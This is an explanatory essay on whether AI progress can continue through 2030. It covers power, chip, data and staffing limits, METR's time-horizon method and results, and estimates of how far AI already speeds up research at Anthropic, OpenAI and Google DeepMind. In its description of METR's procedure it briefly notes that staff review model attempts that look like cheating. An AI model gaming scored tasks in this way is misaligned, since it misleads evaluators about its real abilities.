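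Ostrovsky still thinks the United States will probably manage to supply enough power. Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it, so data centre operators can afford to pay more for it. Getting connected to the grid has been the more immediate problem, and companies have avoided the wait by generating their own power, usually from natural gas. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way. Data centres could also partly shut down when demand peaks. Cutting their annual use by 0.25% in this way could free up 76 gigawatts of existing grid capacity, but few do so, which suggests that it is harder than it sounds.

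In September 2026, the largest operating AI data centre by power capacity on Epoch AI's list was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at an estimated 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that developers can go from empty land to a working site in under two years, and that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a 10-gigawatt site would appear around mid-2029. That would exceed the roughly 7 gigawatts of the largest US power plant, so companies would probably have to link several sites to train one model. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, but it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

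Known construction plans suggest slightly slower growth in computing power. Until June 2026, the computing power of the largest single site had doubled every seven months. The projects Epoch AI was tracking then would increase it from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) Companies may also have plans that Epoch AI did not know about.

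Building on this scale causes conflict with local residents. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose sharply near xAI's first Colossus data centre after the company installed gas turbines. The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in states with many data centres. But an independent market monitor found that data centres accounted for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in the year to early 2026.

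Some opponents want moratoria on new data centres, and the newsletter Faster, Please! links to a report on lawsuits challenging such moratoria as unconstitutional. Local bans can delay a project or push it elsewhere, but they are less likely to stop growth overall because AI computing power is spread across many sites. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold only an estimated 44% of the world's total. National restrictions would have a much larger effect.

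### Training data and researchers

Human-written text could run short before chips or electricity do. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that the supply for training will run out around 2027 to 2029, just as growth in training compute slows. It adds that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already gained in pretraining, rather than create new ones. If so, repeating the growth of the roughly six years after ChatGPT could take another 20 to 25 years.

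Results in mathematics are evidence against the second half of this argument. Models trained with reinforcement learning have solved problems whose answers nobody had written down, so they did more than repeat their training text. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of text, because developers can have a model attempt 100,000 problems and train the next model on the correct solutions. This method works best where a computer can check answers quickly, so the data shortage is most serious for skills such as business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether an answer was right.

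Research has also needed ever more people, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Two more tenfold increases at the same rate would take it to 300,000 by about 2033. Not all of them would be researchers, but the example shows why this growth cannot continue for long. Todd expects the research workforce to keep growing until the end of the decade, with growth slowing in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers by then.

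### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a single training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It expected electric power to be the first limit, followed by the capacity to make chips.

The power supply for AI data centres grew faster than the study projected. Its central estimate was that AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 by 2030. If the United States holds about half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch AI has assumed elsewhere, it already had about 15 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The study used utilities' growth plans and industry forecasts, which did not account for how quickly companies would build their own gas plants.

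Chips turned out to be the tighter constraint. The study did identify packaging and memory as the bottlenecks at the time, and predicted that manufacturers' planned expansion would relieve both. Packaging shortages eased as predicted, but memory became scarcer.

The largest training runs may also have fallen behind the study's trend of fourfold growth a year. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ calculations, only about five times GPT-4's. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would then require nearly sevenfold growth a year. Both Ostrovsky's figure and this growth rate are rough, because AI companies no longer publish much about their training. But the size of a single run is also a weaker measure of progress than it was in 2024, since companies now put so much computing power into experiments, longer thinking and agents.

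Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, again found that growth in computing power, data, hardware and energy could continue to 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons that growth might depart from the trend.

### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

Todd argues that AI is improving because computing power and the research workforce are both growing fast, and that neither can keep up its current rate much beyond 2030. Progress will then slow unless, by that time, AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion and does enough research to make up for the shortage of people. Todd expects this to be settled between 2028 and 2032. If there is no major pause, his very rough estimate is a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% for a slower arrival before 2036, and 30% for other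 outcomes. He says these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

Data on the leading AI companies supports the premise that current growth cannot last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years, leaving them little room to keep growing faster than the industry.

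To keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, at least 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

More recent figures are consistent with this. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

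Todd's second claim, that progress will slow markedly if AI does not break through by about 2030, is less certain. Even if computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, the industry would add half of its existing computing power every year. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because chips would still improve and companies could still train new models. The industry's capacity to run AI agents has also grown faster than its raw computing power. In one year it grew 4.6-fold, by an Epoch AI measure that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

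More investment could also ease some of the limits. TSMC has spent about $150 billion on equipment and factories over the past five years, which is little compared with the trillions in revenue that AI could bring in if current trends held. But factories take years to build, and a supplier that expands for a boom could be left with idle plants if spending fell.

Todd's argument gives little reason to lower the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, because most of the limits only start to take effect around 2028 or 2029. It matters more if superintelligence has not arrived by then. If growth in computing power has slowed and AI still cannot replace researchers, the chance of a breakthrough in each later year falls, and the delay could be much longer than the year or two that forecasters often assume.

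### What a shortage would do first

A shortage of chips would first raise prices, and this has already begun. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting AI chips rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after historically falling about 30% a year. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. Prices could go much higher. Todd estimates that an H100, which rented for about $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If one of those workers could do the job of a professional earning $50 an hour, companies would be willing to pay far more than $2 an hour for the chip.

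As prices rise, chips go to the buyers who can pay most, so the companies most likely to build superintelligence would be the last to run short. Some buyers outside the AI industry have already lost out, because demand for AI memory raised the price of memory for phones, cars and games consoles in 2025. Smaller AI developers and users of less profitable AI services would probably be next. The leading companies can also rent computing power from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

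Once it did, they would have to choose between customers and research. Serving fewer customers would reduce the revenue that pays for future chips. Cutting back on final training runs would free up less than they might hope, because at OpenAI and two Chinese developers that Ostrovsky cites, these runs use less than a quarter of the computing power spent on research and development. Most of the rest goes to experiments and to models that the companies never release. Experiments are the easiest to cut, since cancelling one does not upset a customer or delay a product. But researchers use them to find better algorithms, so a lasting shortage would also slow algorithmic progress. It could likewise hold back AI systems that do research.

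## What AI systems can do now, and where they fall short

To take over AI research, AI systems would have to complete long tasks and judge which work is worth doing. METR has measured the first ability in detail, and AI is improving at it very quickly. There is less evidence on judgment, and it is less favorable to AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage by how long they take people. METR explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first hires skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length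 of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

A model then makes six separate attempts at each task, using software that gives it tools. A program scores the attempts, and staff review any that look like cheating.

METR next fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. If *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off, the curve is:

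chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When the task is as long as the horizon, t/h equals 1 and the chance of success is 50%, which is the point METR reports. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

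The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and models usually finish several times faster. METR counts only work that cannot easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimates were already uncertain before then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

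METR therefore added longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. A horizon of 27 hours is about three and a half working days, though some news reports described it as a working week.

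The new pace is almost twice the long-run rate. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026).

The weakest part of the measurement is the time each task takes a human. For the new tasks, these times are mostly estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

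Doubling a task's length also may not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

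The leading models passed through that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the tasks rather than the models. The easy stretch cannot explain the growth since then. Horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every four months.

### Extending the trend to a year of work

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long as 27 hours, so models would need 6.2 doublings to reach a one-year horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months, until autumn 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would take until mid-2030.

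These dates are not very sensitive to errors in the estimate of today's horizon. If the true figure were 2.3 times shorter, models would need another 1.2 doublings, which would take about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. The later date would then move to early 2031.

The trend could also change. Todd's article for 80,000 Hours mentions the view that a model able to do month-long tasks will already have the skills for year-long ones, in which case growth would speed up. Growth could also slow, because part of the recent speed came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies cannot repeat. Nobody has observed a trend in tasks of several months, because METR has yet to measure a model that can do them.

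An AI system with a 50% time horizon of one year would still fail half of its attempts at tasks that take people a year. According to 80,000 Hours, models in September 2026 could reach 80% reliability only on METR tasks that take people two to three hours. Fitting METR's curve to horizons of three hours at 80% reliability and 27 hours at 50% gives a horizon of about one minute at 99%. This estimate is very rough, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks and 99% is far from both 80% and 50%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

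Unreliability matters less when someone can check the result, because a company can then run a model three times and keep an attempt that passes. Without a good check, the company would not know which attempt to keep. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed 87.5% of the time. But GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, which suggests that attempts are far from independent.

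### How the trend holds up on real work

METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work. They come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier conversations or an unfamiliar company's code. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

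OpenAI has published figures for research tasks that its employees give to AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of about three hours, a ninth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models.

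The inference result suggests that AI isn't good at every task with a checkable answer, since engineers can usually test whether such code works and how fast it runs. The difficulty may be handling enough context, because the existing code is large and a change can break many things.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, horizons on real tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to Faisal. Naam calculates that METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer.

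Those multiples are probably too high. Naam inferred the longer horizons from scores on a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's direct measurements. Compared with the three-hour horizon that 80,000 Hours gives, the real-task horizons would be about 11 times shorter at OpenAI and 20 times shorter at Google. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth were impossible, no system could reach 80%.

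Even a ninefold gap makes a difference to the dates. The table shows when models would reach 2,000 hours from each starting point.

| Starting point | Horizon in late 2026 | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 3 hours | 9.4 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks, about 50% success | 3 hours | 9.4 | autumn 2029 | spring 2032 |

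All three starting points give a date before the end of 2030 at the recent pace, but only one does at the older pace. The last row also assumes that horizons on real tasks grow as fast as METR's. Naam disputes this because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead. But forecasters most need to know how fast real-task horizons grow, and persistently slower growth would push the date well beyond 2030.

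Even a model that reached 2,000 hours might not be able to replace a researcher. Human researchers have no fixed horizon. If they have another year, they drop approaches that have failed, ask colleagues for advice and sometimes change the question. METR sets the question for each task in advance, so a model could do very well on year-long tasks and still be poor at choosing what to work on.

Much research divides into pieces that take days or weeks, so an AI with a horizon of only one month could do most of the labour if people chose the pieces well. On a smaller scale, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company already has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

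AI helps less when it speeds up only part of a job. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a software engineer spends half the week coding and half deciding what to build, coordinating with others and understanding existing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the engineer gets only about 1.8 times as much work done.

### Judgment and simple mistakes

METR's November tests included research tasks that no program could score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

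The evaluation designs have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks more generally. But METR has only a few such tasks, and two grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a rate of improvement. Growth from a 27-hour time horizon can be measured in doublings, but nobody knows how many steps lie between "borderline" and a design that METR would actually use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

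Training probably explains much of the difference. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is quick to get for a proof or a program but slow or disputed for a choice of research direction. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI's abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Models also still make mistakes on questions a child could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8%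 when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

Small error rates add up in this way. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will give four correct answers in a row only about 89% of the time. So the lower score mostly reflects occasional slips, rather than a few kinds of question the models can never answer. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a wrong answer would be surprising, so the error rates do not represent everyday use.

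Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. AI research mostly involves text, code and numbers, so these errors should not slow it much. They matter more for robots and for superintelligence, which would also have to excel at tasks that involve seeing.

### The comparison with mathematics

Patel thinks AI's weakness in judgment will matter less for AI research than it seems, and his main evidence is mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He attributes many of the recent results to the models' persistence and their ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields across more literature than any mathematician could.

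Patel argues that AI research rewards the same strengths. Deep learning has advanced for about 15 years without much new theory, mainly because researchers tried methods and kept the ones that worked. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers knew about attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. An AI that tried many combinations of known ideas might find the next such design sooner.

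The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that success at proof shows this much. In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord grants that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". When AI solved the Millennium Prize problem, it was answering a question that mathematicians had long before recognised as important.

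Patel replies that AI solved it without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so a new field can be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mostly wants a model that learns more efficiently or performs better, and is willing to use a method that nobody fully understands.

I find Patel's reply convincing for work with a clear target.

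Researchers can test by experiment whether a method reaches a given test score with less computing power, without having to explain why it works. Many of the gains in algorithmic efficiency that forecasters count on can be tested this way.

AI systems are weaker when the goal is unclear. To make models better at strategy or at choosing research directions, researchers first need to design evaluations that measure those abilities. METR's staff found none of the models' work on designing evaluations useful. A company that automated everything except this step might produce models that keep improving on existing tests without gaining the abilities those tests miss.

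Checking a result is also much easier in mathematics than in AI research. A computer can verify a formal proof without rerunning the search that found it, while a new training method has to be tested on scarce chips, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. A researcher in 2015 would have faced too many combinations of ideas to test them all, even though the ones that led to the transformer are easy to pick out in hindsight. Good judgment about which combinations to try first would have saved a lot of computing power.

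### What would show that skill carries over

There are some signs that training on checkable problems also improves performance on other tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's o1 became better at legal reasoning although the company did not seem to have trained it for that. METR has also found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its older set, though from a lower starting point. Developers can also use AI to grade answers that no program can check, because judging a strategy is often easier than inventing one. This works only if the grader's judgment is good, and METR's results on philosophical arguments give some reason to doubt that it is.

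A cleaner test would be to take one base model, train it further only on mathematics and code, and compare it with the original on work the training did not cover. Experts would rate the results without knowing which model produced them. Large gains that grew with more training would be strong evidence that the training improves other kinds of work. Comparing successive commercial models cannot show this, because companies change the pretraining, the data and the surrounding software at the same time.

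To measure research taste in AI, a company could ask models and experienced researchers to rank a hundred proposed experiments, then run them all and see whose favourites worked best at large scale. This would be expensive, but much more direct than a coding test. METR could likewise mix evaluation designs from models with designs from its own staff and count how many of each its researchers went on to use.

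OpenAI's figures on employees' tasks offer an easier check, if the company keeps publishing them. If the horizon on those tasks doubles as fast as METR's, real work lags by a roughly constant time, about a year at the current pace. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every few months while the horizon on employees' tasks barely grows, progress on checkable tasks is not carrying over to real work, and the 2028 date for year-long tasks is little help in predicting when AI could run a research programme. In mathematics, Ord would have less reason for doubt if AI systems began posing questions that mathematicians chose to spend years on.

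## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI can speed up research long before it can replace researchers. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI is the main reason. Findings from OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest a much smaller effect. Anthropic has also kept most of the key evidence behind METR's estimate secret.

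### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

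The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score on the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the data, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is probably an underestimate. METR settled on "around twice", but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where AI has been improving most clearly.

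Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit a picture of steady progress with a single jump at Mythos Preview. Outsiders could get that picture by looking only at released models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that an unusually large training run might explain the Mythos jump, in which case progress would slow again. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

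METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. An index rising 1.9 times as fast as before has sped up by 0.9 times its old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7. The overall speed-up from AI is therefore about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues also use.

Readers cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. The redacted evidence may not be conclusive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

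Anthropic's public statements about how much AI speeds up its work were more cautious than its private ones, which makes it less likely that the company was exaggerating to impress investors. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In a private version, it gave a central estimate slightly under two and said a higher figure was plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

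### From doubled progress to tenfold labour uplift

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on other things. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that this speedup is about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

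The calculation splits effective compute into algorithms, which AI researchers improve, and training compute, which grows as the company buys chips. If training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Let *a* be the share of past growth in effective compute that came from algorithms, and *k* the factor by which algorithmic progress must speed up. Overall progress doubles when:

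(1 − a) + a × k = 2

If algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of past growth, *k* is between 3 and 2.5 respectively. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step is to ask how much faster researchers must work to speed up algorithmic progress that much. They need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

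pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its usual trend, doubling the pace of AI research takes four times the labour (a labour uplift of 4), and tripling it takes nine times.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so the extra labour has to come from AI. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress the uplift needs to be about ten, though it could be much higher or lower.

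Cotra compares an uplift of ten to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and so doing everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. Having ten times as many researchers would not have the same effect, because people in large teams duplicate work and wait for one another.

The answer depends heavily on the first number in the calculation. The table shows the first two steps for smaller speed-ups, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

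| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Basis | Speed-up needed in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cotra's starting point | 2.5 to 3 | about 6 to 9 |
| 1.7 | METR's 1.9, with AI causing 80% of the increase | 2.1 to 2.4 | about 4 to 6 |
| 1.3 | METR's 1.4 for all developers, with the same 80% | 1.5 to 1.6 | about 2 to 2.5 |

The range of results that METR considers reasonable therefore includes both a large uplift and one that many software companies might recognise.

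### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 in October, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to ten. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff picked emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work (Tadepalli, 2026, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*). METR itself treats the polls as very loose evidence.

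People are poor at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI tools explains part of that error, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with them. But METR (2026) still objected in May to Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

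Tadepalli suspects that staff generalise from their best days. He wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold speed-up on one task, which he would not claim for all his work. The wording may also matter, because someone who readily reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to report being 1,100% more productive.

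It is better to ask what researchers would give up to keep their AI. In April, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, if this were true, Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without it. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt considered this very unlikely.

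Tadepalli applies the same test to an uplift of seven. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's that gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra does:

research progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by seven, a company could lose 91% of its experiment compute and still make progress as fast as it would without AI. Tadepalli doubts that many Anthropic researchers would accept that trade. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question for a November report. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2, an older one. Under the formula, that implies a labour multiplier of only about 1.3.

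But the 1.3 figure is the gain from newer AI over GPT-5.2, which is already a capable model, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher. Even so, the OpenAI answers are hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift, unless OpenAI's researchers get far less from AI than Anthropic's do.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the true gain, but warns that others at METR disagree with the result.

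Kwa's simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only coding. Their overall uplift is then the square root of the increase in code, so an eightfold increase gives an uplift of about 2.8. This figure changes little when Kwa varies how easily extra code can substitute for other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers code about 23 times faster but spend only a sixth of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.75. If it is a very good substitute, they code only about four times faster but spend nearly all their time on it, and the uplift is 3.1.

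A bigger problem is that the new code may be worth less per line. AI may help most with low-stakes code, which would bring the uplift down to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. By a rough estimate, developers in METR's 2025 experiment wrote 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for both effects gives an uplift of about two. Researchers also build things they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

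Kwa's figure is for the spring, and AI has improved since. It also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. Even so, a tenfold speedup by October would have required a very large change. In Kwa's simplest model, even if code output had doubled again to 16 times its old level, everything else researchers do would also have had to go more than six times faster. In April, Anthropic said that AI was mostly speeding up engineering and had much less effect on research judgment.

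In Cotra's calculation, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That fits METR's figure for all developers better than its figure for Anthropic alone.

### Experiments and the other laboratories

Tadepalli thinks the weakest point in Cotra's calculation is its assumption that experiment compute stayed on trend. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has good reason to give them more chips, since otherwise they would spend more time waiting for results.

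If experiment compute rises as much as labour uplift, the square root in Cotra's second step no longer applies. Doubling algorithmic progress then takes twice the labour and twice the experiment compute, so an uplift of 2 to 3, close to Kwa's estimate, would be enough. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses the same reasoning to put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

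The cause of the speedup matters a lot for forecasting, even if AI deserves credit for the extra experiments because Anthropic would not have run them without it. AI that speeds up research can improve itself and speed up research further. Extra experiments need chips, and a company can devote more of its computing power to experiments only until it has little left for customers and final training runs.

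Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress by October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

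A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, though AI might help a company release models more often without making each year's improvement larger, or its effect might have grown over the autumn. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, and an executive has commercial reasons to describe his laboratory as part of the race.

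Google's recent success is some evidence against the idea that AI-driven research already decides who leads. Tadepalli notes that six months earlier Google's best public model was far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it has since caught up on many benchmarks. If Anthropic's researchers had been working ten times faster, a rival without a significant speed-up should have struggled to close the gap. Anthropic may still have much stronger unreleased models, so this is only modest evidence.

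OpenAI believes that AI is meaningfully accelerating its research. Its researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than either.

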